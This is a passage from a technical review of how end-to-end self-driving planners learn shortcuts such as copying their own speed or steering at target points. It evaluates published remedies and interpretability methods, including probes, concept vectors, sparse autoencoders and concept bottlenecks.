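| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 |

With blank images the network detected nothing, yet its average error, the usual score, rose by only 9 centimetres. The images did help somewhat, since without them the planner crossed the road edge in 3.71% of plans instead of 2.47%.

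The results with false speeds are weaker evidence of a fault than the results with blank images. Changing the speed by half in either direction gave an error of about 3.2 metres, and setting it to zero gave almost twice that. A planner that just multiplies speed by time would produce this pattern, but a sensible planner would also plan a much shorter path if its input indicated that the car was standing still. However, a policy that relies on images of the road should not plan much the same path when those images are blank.

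Li and colleagues also looked at the internal feature maps of their own simple planner. In the version without ego status, the maps were most active in front of the car. In the version with ego status, they were often active close around the car or behind it, and Li and colleagues concluded that this version had learned almost nothing useful from the images. The feature maps pointed to the shortcut in this case, but they could be compared with maps from a version without the shortcut, which a developer usually doesn't have.

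Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy", and it did poorly in closed-loop tests. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, it had a driving score of 18.05 out of 100 and completed no route without an infraction, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025). Its open-loop error on Bench2Drive's recordings was also large, at 3.64 metres compared with 0.91 for VAD-Base. Those recordings cover 44 kinds of difficult situation, so part of the problem with nuScenes was its uneventful driving rather than open-loop testing itself.

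### Steering for the next target point

In CARLA, many policies receive a target point, a location in the centre of the lane on the intended route. The points are about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, asked why policies with this input finished long routes even though their training included no recovery from steering errors. Under the usual account of distribution shift, small errors should have carried the car off the road.

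TransFuser, a widely used policy that combines camera images with laser scans, completed 56% of the route on average when trained with plain commands such as "turn right", and strayed far from the route 0.86 times per kilometre. When trained with target points instead, it completed 84% and never strayed that far.

Jaeger and colleagues then forced the car out of its lane and found that two such policies planned paths to the nearest target point. In the recordings, the expert's path always passes through these points, so a policy that heads for them is almost always right. When the next point is close, heading for it brings the car back to the centre of its lane and corrects the accumulated error.

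Steering straight for the target point is dangerous when the point is far away. Suppose the car is 15 metres short of a left turn and the next point is 15 metres beyond it. A straight line to that point passes more than 10 metres inside the corner. In an unfamiliar town at night, the policies TransFuser and TCP cut turns this way and drove into the opposing lane.

As an additional task, TransFuser predicts a map of the surrounding road from its internal features. This map was fairly accurate during the cut turn, so the network had the information it needed, but its planned path still bent towards the target point. Checking whether the network could recognise the road would therefore have missed the fault.

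Jaeger and colleagues suspected the step between the features and the plan, which averaged the features over all positions and so discarded where things were. They replaced it with attention over an 8-by-8 grid of features. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, with the steering corrected to match, reduced those collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

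### Experts that see more than the learner

The bias remained after this repair. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that an improved TransFuser still steered aggressively toward a target point in the next lane, ignoring traffic, and did the same when the point was inside an obstacle. They saw this in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, so poor vision was an unlikely explanation.

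They give two reasons for the shortcut. First, a single point doesn't specify how to get there, for instance when to change lanes, so heading straight for it is an easy substitute for working out the route. Second, the network received the point's coordinates only in a small final stage that refined the path, where they could hardly interact with information about the scene.

Nguyen and colleagues found another problem with CARLA's expert. It reads positions directly from the simulator, so it can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, which gives the learner an example of braking with no visible reason. This is the hidden cause that Ortega and colleagues analysed, and Nguyen and colleagues could remove it by rewriting the expert.

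Their new expert ignores road users outside the learner's view and considers only traffic lights visible to the camera. It also brakes for visible hazards nearby, even when its exact calculations predict no collision, and slows down at night and in heavy rain. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues from the same group had already found that the expert's style strongly affects the learner.

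Nguyen and colleagues made the changes one after another and measured the driving score after each one. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, while Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long.

| Change, each added to the ones above | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
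| Three target points (previous, current and next) | 42.1 | 89.3 |

More than half of the gain on the long routes came from the expert, while on the short routes, how the target points were treated mattered more. The difference made by the last step on the long routes is within the variation between training runs.

With more data and sensors, the policy reached 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to the expert's 96.8. But weakening the shortcut made the car stray from its route more often, because the policy no longer steered back to the next target point after an error.

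### Separating speed from the scene

Several remedies from 2025 and 2026 start from VAD. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute the planner's over-reliance on ego status to VAD adding it early, while the network is still building its top-down picture of the scene. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds this picture without ego status and plans from it, while the other uses ego status and skips the detailed analysis of road users and lanes. Another module combines the two branches' outputs into a final path.

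The branch without ego status produced blurred features for moving objects, so it is trained to imitate features from the other branch. Tang and colleagues concede that this could leak some information about speed into it, though they expect very little.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, adapt a formula from causal inference. If a context Z, such as being at a junction, influences both the scene features S and the expert's plan Y, then

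P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Suppose the expert slows for a braking car ahead 90% of the time at junctions and 50% elsewhere. If 80% of the recorded braking by cars ahead happens at junctions, the plain average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The adjustment formula instead weights the two rates by the share of all driving at junctions and elsewhere. If 20% of driving is at junctions, it gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. The adjustment removes the part of the link between the car ahead braking and the expert slowing that arises only because cars ahead brake more often at junctions.

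In practice, the contexts come from sorting a trained VAD's features into ten groups for objects, three for map elements and six for the movements of road users. None of the groups represents the car's own speed. The new network estimates the part of each feature that these groups predict and subtracts a scaled version of it. The groups may not correspond to real confounders. A planner that can see the junction also has good reason to use that knowledge, as Spencer and colleagues argued about policies that observe everything relevant.

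Both studies repeated the false-speed test on nuScenes, each with its own version of the VAD baseline.

| Planner | Error with true speed | Error with speed set to zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 4.93 m |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 m | 4.08 m | 3.61 m |
| VAD-Tiny | 0.74 m | 6.94 m | 6.20 m |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 4.80 m | 4.26 m |

Both papers describe their planners as much more robust. The increase in error was 27% and 31% smaller, but the error still grew roughly ninefold in all four planners. In Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD and VAD each lost just under 30 points when their speed inputs were fixed at zero.

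The *CausalVAD* paper also compares attention maps from a scene in which another vehicle cuts in. VAD-Tiny's map highlights the car's own past path, while CausalVAD's highlights the other vehicle, which is consistent with CausalVAD having removed the shortcut. But the comparison uses a single chosen scene, and attention weights can be high for regions that hardly affect the output.

### Training on lanes instead of the human's exact path

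Huang and colleagues look for the cause of causal confusion in the training target. A human's path contains small deviations due to driving style, weather or imprecise control, and no cue in the scene explains them. Their method therefore changes what the planner learns to output:

1. The recorded path determines which lane the car should be in, and the planner learns to select that lane.
2. Wherever a point of the recorded path lies near the centre of the lane, the lane centre replaces it as the target.
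3. The loss grows when the planned path overlaps with the predicted position of another road user.

In merging and overtaking, plain imitation succeeded in 14.9% of trials and the full method in 54.2%. A version trained without any loss for imitating the path succeeded in 33.4%, more often than plain imitation, although it matched the human driving in recordings far less closely, with an error of 2.89 metres instead of 0.87.

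The table compares the three methods on Bench2Drive. The baselines differ between studies, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Driving score, before and after | Routes without infractions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveAD | 44.4 → 49.5 | 16.9% → 19.2% |
| CausalVAD | 42.7 → 49.8 | 14.2% → 19.4% |
| Training on lanes and predicted movements | 42.4 → 78.1 | 15.0% → 48.6% |

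Huang and colleagues achieved by far the largest gain, but they didn't alter the speed or any other suspected cue, so the result doesn't show that the gain came from reducing causal confusion. Any planner can learn something useful from lane centres and a penalty for collisions. The ride also became rougher, with the comfort score falling from 46.0 to 12.4. All three methods still score well below the 95.2 that Nguyen and colleagues achieved with different training data and more sensors.

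Better perception alone may not help much. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) ran the same tests on planners that receive exact positions from the simulator and planners that work from sensors, and found that exact positions gave no large inherent advantage.

### Adding speed and target points late

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), published in November, treats both shortcuts as a matter of timing. KE:SAI is a research group that includes Nguyen, Jaeger and Geiger. Their policy receives two images from the front camera, one current and one from a second earlier, together with the car's speed. It can also receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Training has three stages:

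1. The network learns to recognise the road and other road users from images, with no speed and no target points.
2. A planner joins it and learns to drive with the speed as an input, still without target points.
3. The target points are added, while the part that processes images stays fixed.

The network learns to do without an easy cue before the cue becomes available. In a comparison with equal compute, this order worked better than providing target points from the start.

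In the second stage, the planner has no target point to indicate which road to take at a fork, where some recorded drivers go left and others go right. A network trained to output a single best guess would aim between the two roads. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion model, which can learn both paths and output one of them.

In the third stage, training removes each target point with a probability of 0.91. All three are missing in about 75% of the samples (0.91³), so the planner has to rely on vision. If the removals are independent, all three are present in only about 0.07% of the samples (0.09³).

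As with ChauffeurNet's dropout, the planner could still use the shortcut whenever the cue is present. This is less likely because so few examples include target points, but it is still possible.

The protection against copying the speed is weaker because the speed is present throughout the second and third stages. The earlier image should help the planner judge movement without relying on the speed, but Wen and colleagues found that past images can also contribute to the copycat problem.

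The finished policy has 68 million parameters and trains in under a day on one machine with eight GPUs, using about 1,800 hours of public recordings. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, it outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which had 80,000 hours of training data, and Alpamayo 1.5. The result is strong for the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much the policy still relies on speed.

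### Giving up human trajectories

One possible way to avoid shortcuts learned by copying people is to train without human paths as targets. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a camera-based planner trained this way. First, a teacher called DriveRL learns by trial and error in a simulator. It receives exact information about the scene and a reward for reaching its goal safely, lawfully and comfortably. Then the student, DriveZero, learns to reproduce the teacher's paths from camera images.

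If the teacher, DriveRL, relied on its own speed in a harmful way during training, it would crash in the simulator and lose reward. The student faces no such penalty because it learns from recorded frames and never drives during training. It receives the car's motion and a navigation command along with the images. This is still behaviour cloning, with a machine as the expert, and the car's present speed still predicts much of the teacher's path. The teacher also has exact knowledge that the student lacks, which is the mismatch Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce.

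An experiment on NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives, separates the effect of using a teacher's paths from the effect of adding other destinations. A student trained on human paths scored 93.92, and replacing these with the teacher's paths lowered the score slightly, to 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when the teacher also demonstrated what to do in the same scene with other destinations, which a recording can't provide. The benefit came from seeing several correct answers for one scene.

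Extra destinations weaken one spurious correlation, because the same image and speed now go with different paths, but they may also teach the student to depend more on the command. The main experiments in *DriveZero* include no test with a false speed or command, so they don't show whether the student uses either as a shortcut.

In several encouraging examples from recorded scenes, the human hesitates or stays stopped on a clear road, while a version of DriveZero trained on additional simulated scenes plans to drive on instead of copying the human. Xiaomi has also tested DriveRL in real traffic on a small fleet, but the teacher drove the cars, using the output of separate detection and mapping systems, rather than the camera-based student.

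### Closed-loop simulation before the road

Closed-loop simulation has a great advantage over tests with altered inputs because nobody has to guess the misleading cue in advance. The policy drives, and any trouble a shortcut causes shows up in its driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. Relying on ego speed or target points can cause failures of these kinds.

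CARLA draws its streets with computer graphics, while HUGSIM and AlpaSim reconstruct real recorded scenes and update the camera images as the simulated car moves. In one HUGSIM scene, the car ahead brakes suddenly. DrivoR-Scale, a planner trained on human paths, keeps its speed and hits it, while DriveZero slows down in time. The crash would be expected if DrivoR-Scale copies its own motion, but it could also happen if the planner detected the brake lights too late.

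Testing in simulation also shows when a high benchmark score overstates driving ability. The version of DriveZero with extra simulated scenes scores 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human driver's 94.8, but it completes only 34.6% of the route on average in HUGSIM's hard scenarios.

A shortcut can go unnoticed in a simulator that supplies a perfect cue. CARLA's target points lie exactly in the centre of the lane, so a policy that steers towards them usually scores better. If a navigation system on a real road placed a point a few metres to the side, the same policy might follow it off the road. Developers could check for this by moving the target points in the simulator, or by pushing the car out of its lane as Jaeger and colleagues did.

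Short tests miss other failures. HiP-AD, a camera-based policy, scores 86.8 on Bench2Drive's short routes but 7 on the long routes of Longest6 v2. According to Nguyen and colleagues, simulators that replay or reconstruct recordings can't test long drives, which leaves CARLA as the only widely used option. Testing a policy in a town it was trained on is also too easy. On 12-kilometre routes in one CARLA town, Nguyen and colleagues' policy scored 14.65 when its training data included that town and 4.04 when the town was left out.

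Reconstructed traffic is most reliable close to the recorded drive. If the simulated car has left the recorded path, another car that enters at its recorded time may appear in an impossible place or collide with it. During DriveRL's training, the simulator therefore adds such a car only if the policy's car is within 5 metres of its recorded position. Although Li and colleagues found problems with recordings, they cite unrealistic traffic and images in simulation as reasons to keep using them.

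Altering a policy's inputs while it drives can help identify the cause of a crash. Tang and colleagues did this when they tested AdaptiveAD. Halving the speed input lowered VAD's driving score on Bench2Drive only from 44.4 to 41.2, but raising it by half lowered the score to 22.8. On the nuScenes recordings, the two alterations produced almost the same distance error, 3.05 and 3.22 metres. The higher speed input appeared more dangerous there only in the collision rate, which was 1.05%, compared with 0.63% when the speed was halved.

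## Probing and editing concepts inside the planner

Feeding a planner false speeds or blank images tests it from outside. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer of the network outputs between the images and the planned path. In later layers, these numbers should describe the scene in terms that matter for driving. If engineers could find the numbers that represent "red light" or "own speed", they could check which of them a plan depends on, and perhaps switch off a shortcut without retraining the network.

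### Linear probes

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio introduced it in 2016 to study how well a simple classifier can separate classes of image at successive layers, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). Researchers run the trained network on labelled scenes, save the activations h of one layer and fit

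ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

Here ŷ is the estimated probability that a property, such as a red light, is present. The list w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the network. For a quantity such as speed, the probe omits σ so that it can output any number. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes separate speed probes at many layers of driving models that combine vision and language, which can show where in the network the information is available.

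A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the planner uses it. Suppose the last layer before the output holds just two numbers:

h = (light, speed)

Suppose the light is 1 for red and 0 for green, the speed is 0 when the car is stopped and 1 at normal driving speed, and the planned speed always equals the current speed. A probe with weights (1, 0) then predicts the light's value perfectly.

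| Scene | State (light, speed) | Probe's answer | Planned speed | Planned speed with the light set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a red light | (1, 0) | Red | 0 | 0 |
| Driving through a green light | (0, 1) | Green | 1 | 1 |
| Approaching a red light | (1, 1) | Red | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped as the light turns green | (0, 0) | Green | 0 | 0 |

The policy runs the red light in the third scene and has the inertia problem in the fourth. The probe is right in all four scenes, but only the ablation in the last column shows that the light has no effect on the plan.

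Setting the speed to 0 would reveal nothing in the fourth scene, because the car is already stopped. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute nothing to the speed of a stopped car. An engineer would have to set the speed to 1.

A probe may also seem to find a property that the layer doesn't represent. If the layer held only the speed, a probe trained on ordinary recordings could output "red" whenever the car stood still, and it would often be right. Motzkus and Bernhard guard against a related error by testing their probes on separate drives, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a street from its training data. A probe could still infer the light from the speed, so the test also needs scenes in which the speed doesn't match the light, like the last two in the table.

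### Probes for where other cars will go

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether driving policies anticipate the movements of other vehicles. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning on up to 80,000 recorded Waymo scenes and another by trial and error in a simulator. Both policies receive a map and data about nearby vehicles instead of camera images.

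The probes divide the surroundings into an 8-by-8 grid and predict which square another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. Because some of this is easy to predict from the raw inputs, Jeon and colleagues also fitted probes to those inputs and counted only the improvement over that baseline. For the cloned policy, the improvement grew with the size of the training set up to about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off.

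In simulated collisions, the probe's signal for the cloned policy became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last second before impact. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policy picks out the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it. That is plausible, but a weak signal from a linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't extract.

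Their clearest evidence of a shortcut came from deleting vehicles. With every other vehicle gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have been easier. The effect shrank as the training set grew. Nobody had planted this dependence on traffic, and closed-loop driving in altered scenes exposed it, not the probes. The policies may use other cars to infer where the road goes, as Roelofs and colleagues suspected of their forecasters, or they may have seen few empty roads in training.

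Jeon and colleagues also used the probes to edit the network's predictions. Let g be the activations for one other vehicle at an early layer. The edit is

g′ = g + (α / |S|) · Σₛ wₛ

where S is the set of prediction times, wₛ is the probe's list of weights for a chosen grid square at time s, and α sets the strength. Adding these weights pushes the network towards "this vehicle will be in that square". A second probe, at a later layer, then reads where the policy's own car is going to be.

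In some scenes they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The second probe's reading changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the cloned policy and in 37 of 58 for the other, so information about other vehicles reaches the part of the network that this probe reads. But changing the reading doesn't necessarily change the car's action. In the example with the light and the speed, editing the light would change a probe's reading but not the planned speed. Letting the edited policies drive in the simulator would have been a better test of whether corrected predictions prevent collisions.

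### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation, which Adebayo and colleagues tested on X-rays, takes the output into account. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed it in 2018 under the name TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. A linear classifier separates the activations of examples with the concept, such as a red light, from those of examples without it. The vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. For an input x with activations h(x), the method computes

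S(x) = ∇F(h(x)) · v

where F is the network's output as a function of these activations. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of test inputs for which it is positive. Kim and colleagues worked with image classifiers, where F is the score for a class, but for a driving policy F could be the planned speed.

In the example above, the planned speed depends only on the second number, so its gradient is (0, 1). If the tester finds the correct direction for the light, v = (1, 0), then S(x) = 0 and the light correctly appears to have no influence.

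However, the tester may not find that direction. Suppose the car is standing still in every example with a red light and moving in every other example. Both numbers then separate the two sets equally well, and the classifier may return v = (1, −1)/√2. This gives S(x) = −0.71 in every scene, so the tester would wrongly conclude that red lights make the policy slow down. The correlation that led the policy to rely on its speed would also prevent the test from detecting the fault. Adding examples of cars moving towards a red light and standing at a green one would correct the direction.

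The score also ignores the size of the effect. A concept that lowers the planned speed by a millimetre per second in every scene gets the same score as one that stops the car. Somebody also has to think of the concept before testing it, as with the hospital tag on the X-rays.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a combination of a few directions from a larger set:

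z = ReLU(TopK(Wx, k)), x̂ = Dz

The matrix W turns the activations into a list of candidate features. TopK sets all but the k largest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and z gives the amount of each direction in the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

The usual argument for SAEs is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network has more features to represent than it has units. An SAE feature is supposed to represent only one thing. Researchers name it by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

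An SAE is trained only to copy the activations. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on a general-purpose image encoder and found that the features most prominent in the reconstruction need not be the ones useful for prediction. An SAE feature called "red light", like a successful probe for red lights, therefore doesn't show that the planner relies on that feature. Testing this requires changing the feature and running the rest of the network.

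### The "car ahead" feature

Motzkus and Bernhard did this for two planners, GTRS and iPad, which both score a set of candidate paths and choose the best. The SAE sits just before the scoring stage, so every candidate path gets its own list of features. In GTRS, separate outputs, called heads, each estimate how well a path would do on one criterion, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights or making progress.

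Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve SAEs for GTRS and chose one with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time. One of their criteria was how clearly the features represent ego status. To measure this, they took the highest correlation of any single feature with each of speed, acceleration and the route command. The average for the chosen SAE was 0.85, so the car's own motion is easy to read from individual features. Zeroing those features would have directly tested the ego-status shortcut, but they report no such test.

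To connect features to heads, they proceed as follows:

1. For each head f and feature zᵢ, estimate the influence as ∂f/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ), where z̄ᵢ is the feature's average value.
2. Take the features with the largest estimates, set each one to its average and measure how much the head's output actually changes.
3. Discard the links that are weak compared with the strongest link to the same head.

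The measurement in step 2 is an ablation, so it is evidence about what the heads use as well as what the layer contains.

Several features became active when a vehicle was ahead of the car. They differed in their sensitivity to the vehicle's distance, type and colour, which recalls the 2019 policy that reacted better to cars in common colours. Motzkus and Bernhard traced these features and found that they influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Their explanation for one of them, neuron 58, is that the network has learned a correlation between a vehicle close in front and the presence of a junction or traffic light.

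This is a good candidate for a shortcut that nobody planted and that an explanation method found before any crash. The weak point is the feature's name, which comes from the scenes in which the feature is most active, and the tracing used only ten such scenes per feature. If many of them show queues at traffic lights, neuron 58 may respond partly to the lights, and its influence on the traffic-light score would be reasonable. Editing the scenes could settle this, by removing the car ahead while keeping the light, or by changing the light while keeping the car.

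There is also no evidence that the correlation does harm. GTRS scores 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance on the benchmark, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The correlation would be dangerous when the car is first in line at a red light, as with the planner of Samsami and colleagues, which had no information about traffic lights.

The same features also have a sensible role, since they influenced the collision heads much more strongly for candidate paths that would hit the vehicle ahead than for safe paths. Switching them off to remove the traffic-light correlation might therefore make the planner worse at avoiding collisions.

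Motzkus and Bernhard point out that the design of the heads makes tracing harder. The traffic-light head gives its highest score when there is no traffic light in the scene. A high score thus reflects the absence of a violation, but attribution methods work best on things that are present. They suggest that future planners score violations directly and convert the result afterwards.

Motzkus and Bernhard's most straightforward finding is that iPad evidently ignores what is behind the car. Removing the rear camera's image left the feature activations unchanged, and there was no measurable gradient from the output to that camera. This could be dangerous in a lane change, although it isn't a shortcut, and they suspect that other planners trained on the same NAVSIM recordings may also ignore what is behind the car. An engineer could also have found the problem without an SAE, by comparing the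 planned paths with and without the rear image.

### Zeroing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by switching off features. Neuron 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and neurons 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and ran the planner on the NAVSIM evaluation scenes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | SAE inserted, nothing removed | Three features zeroed |
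|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Stays in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Drives in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No collisions that are its own fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeps enough time before a possible collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The planner's overall score was 0.524 without an SAE. Inserting the SAE lowered the score slightly because its reconstruction is imperfect, so the gain over the original planner is 0.069, smaller than the 0.096 gain over the planner with the SAE inserted.

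That is still a sizeable gain without retraining, but it's weak evidence that the method found and removed a shortcut. Motzkus and Bernhard name no concept for any of the three features, so it's unclear what cue the planner stopped using. They chose the features for their influence on the heads, not because a planner should ignore what they represent. The "car ahead" feature with the suspicious link to traffic lights was not among them, and traffic-light compliance hardly changed.

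The overall score also varies a good deal for reasons unrelated to removing a concept. Five of the twelve SAEs were of the same basic type as the chosen one and differed only in their number of features and how many were active at once. With nothing removed, their overall scores ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. The best beat the original planner by 0.028 just by copying its activations imperfectly. It would be useful to zero three random features of similar strength many times and see how often the score rises as much, but the paper reports no such control.

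The drop in progress suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the edited planner has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something because it covers less ground. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative. In their examples, the edited planner replaces fast, risky paths with moderate ones that stay in the lane. This may well be better driving, but weakening a general preference for fast paths would have the same effect as removing a misleading cue.

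The paper describes no separate set of scenes for choosing the features, so they may have been chosen and tested on the same scenes, and the selection may fit peculiarities of that dataset. This risk is reduced because the selection relied on the scores that the heads predict, while the table uses the benchmark's own assessment of the chosen paths. Still, repeating the test on recordings from another city would give stronger evidence.

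The paper reports improved "closed-loop behavior", although its introduction describes NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. The test scores planned paths and doesn't measure how the edited planner's own driving affects what it faces later in a route. This matters for an edit that makes the car more hesitant, because in closed-loop driving the hesitation could add up until the car gets stuck.

### Features of a planner trained on Waymo recordings

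In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a smaller planner of their own. The planner receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route command to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks the one it predicts will be closest to the human driver's. The network builds a single list of 384 numbers, called the query, from the motion and the command, then updates it with information from the image. The SAE represents the final query using at most 24 of 384 possible features.

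Without using any labels, a clustering program sorted many of these features into four groups, which corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow driving straight ahead and fast driving straight ahead. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy. The features are well organised, but it is unsurprising that the command and the past motion can be recovered from the query, because the planner receives both as inputs and feeds them directly into the query.

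Gagvani and colleagues therefore measured how much the features depend on the image. They ran each of 9,000 images with every combination of three commands and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at a steady 5.96 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variance in the resulting 54,000 lists of features came from each input and from combinations of inputs.

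| Source of variation | Share of feature variance |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the command, the motion or both | 18.5% |
| Command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Command in combination with motion | 16.9% |

A combination of inputs counts separately when the effect of one depends on another, for instance if a red light changes the features more when the car is moving. Two thirds of the variance does not involve the image. These figures can't show whether the planner mostly ignores the road or uses the image enough.

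One reason is that the shares depend on which inputs the researchers choose. For example, a feature might be the car's speed plus an image signal whose variance is 1. If half of the test runs use a speed of 0 and half a speed of 6 metres per second, speed contributes a variance of 9, or 90% of the total. If the two speeds are 5 and 6, it contributes 0.25, or 20%, even though the network is the same. Gagvani and colleagues chose two very different motions and gave the three commands equal weight, although most commands in ordinary driving are to go straight. They also balanced the images so that half came from stationary cars.

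The other reason is that features can vary without affecting the path. Later parts of the network can ignore a feature that varies a lot and depend heavily on one that hardly varies. In the example of the light and the speed, the light could account for half the variance without ever changing the plan.

Speed also affects the planned path without passing through the query's features. The planner computes each path by starting from the car's measured speed and adding the accelerations and turns it derives from the query. This makes physical sense because a car can't change its speed instantly. But if the query contributed nothing, the planner would continue straight at the current speed, a rule that came closer to the human's path on nuScenes than some camera-based planners did. So an analysis of the query's features can't measure the planner's full reliance on speed.

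### When a feature's name and its effect disagree

Gagvani and colleagues edited images while keeping the motion and the command the same, to find out which features respond to the camera image. One program detected the objects in a scene, a second proposed a suitable change, and a third edited the image. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

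In one scene, turning the light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping. This is better evidence that the planner uses the light than any reading of its features, though it is a single example.

For the features that responded most to each edit, they then measured how much the feature's activity rose or fell after an edit that should make the car stop. They compared this with how much the planned braking changed when they raised the feature directly, without changing the image. If a feature represents "stop for this light", both changes should be positive. The two had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edits accounts for only about 3% of the variance in its effect on braking.

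The comparison may understate the features' influence. An edit changes many features at once, and they may produce braking only in combination. Gagvani and colleagues also raised each feature in the scenes where it was already most active, which did not necessarily include traffic lights. Even so, an engineer could not use these results to identify which feature makes the car stop at a red light.

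Gagvani and colleagues also compared what can be read from a feature with how the planner uses it. For 270 features, they calculated how strongly each one correlates with a property of the planned path in ordinary scenes, then raised the feature and measured the effect on that property.

| Property of the path | Features whose correlation and effect have the same sign | Correlation between the two across features |
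|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |

For sideways displacement and braking, a feature's ordinary correlation gives some idea of its effect. Across features, the two are fairly strongly correlated, although their signs often disagree, probably because a few strong features behave as expected while many weak ones do not. For curvature, a guess based on the ordinary correlation would be wrong more often than right.

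Feature 137 controls braking best. Raising it increased the planned braking in all 64 scenes tested. But it belongs to the group for fast driving straight ahead, whose most typical scenes have slightly less braking than average. Someone who named the feature after its group would have called it something like "fast, clear road" and expected raising it to reduce braking. Perhaps it represents a need to slow down that arises mostly at high speed.

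Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that their study includes no closed-loop driving. They did show that the features have some practical use, since a small extra network that used them to choose among the 50 paths reduced the average error by 3.44%. The same network reduced it by 2.74% using the raw activations, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the SAE.

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on vision-language-action models for robot manipulation and could steer a robot's movements through single features. These models take images and instructions and output movements, as do some recent driving models, such as AutoVLA. Gagvani and colleagues build on that work, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also studies SAEs for these models. Steering a robot through a feature shows that the feature can affect its movements, but not that the robot relied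 on a misleading cue.

### Planners that have to go through named concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, engineers can build a planner that has to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates a list of named concepts from the input, and another part computes the action from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x), a = h(ĉ)

Suppose a model chooses its action using only its estimates of a list of named concepts. If "red light" is on the list and "billboard" is not, a billboard can in principle affect the action only by changing the estimate of a listed concept. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) describes such a model, which predicts control commands from a sequence of driving scenes, and reports that it was competitive with ordinary networks.

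A planner with a concept bottleneck can still take shortcuts by relying too heavily on a relevant concept, such as "car ahead is braking" or the car's own speed. But this reliance should be easy to test, because an engineer can change one concept estimate and recompute the action.

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a real car. Their system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), adds a layer of concepts to an existing planner from Motional, and they showed the driver which concept was active. Kenny told MIT News that such feedback "lets you test the system during deployment".

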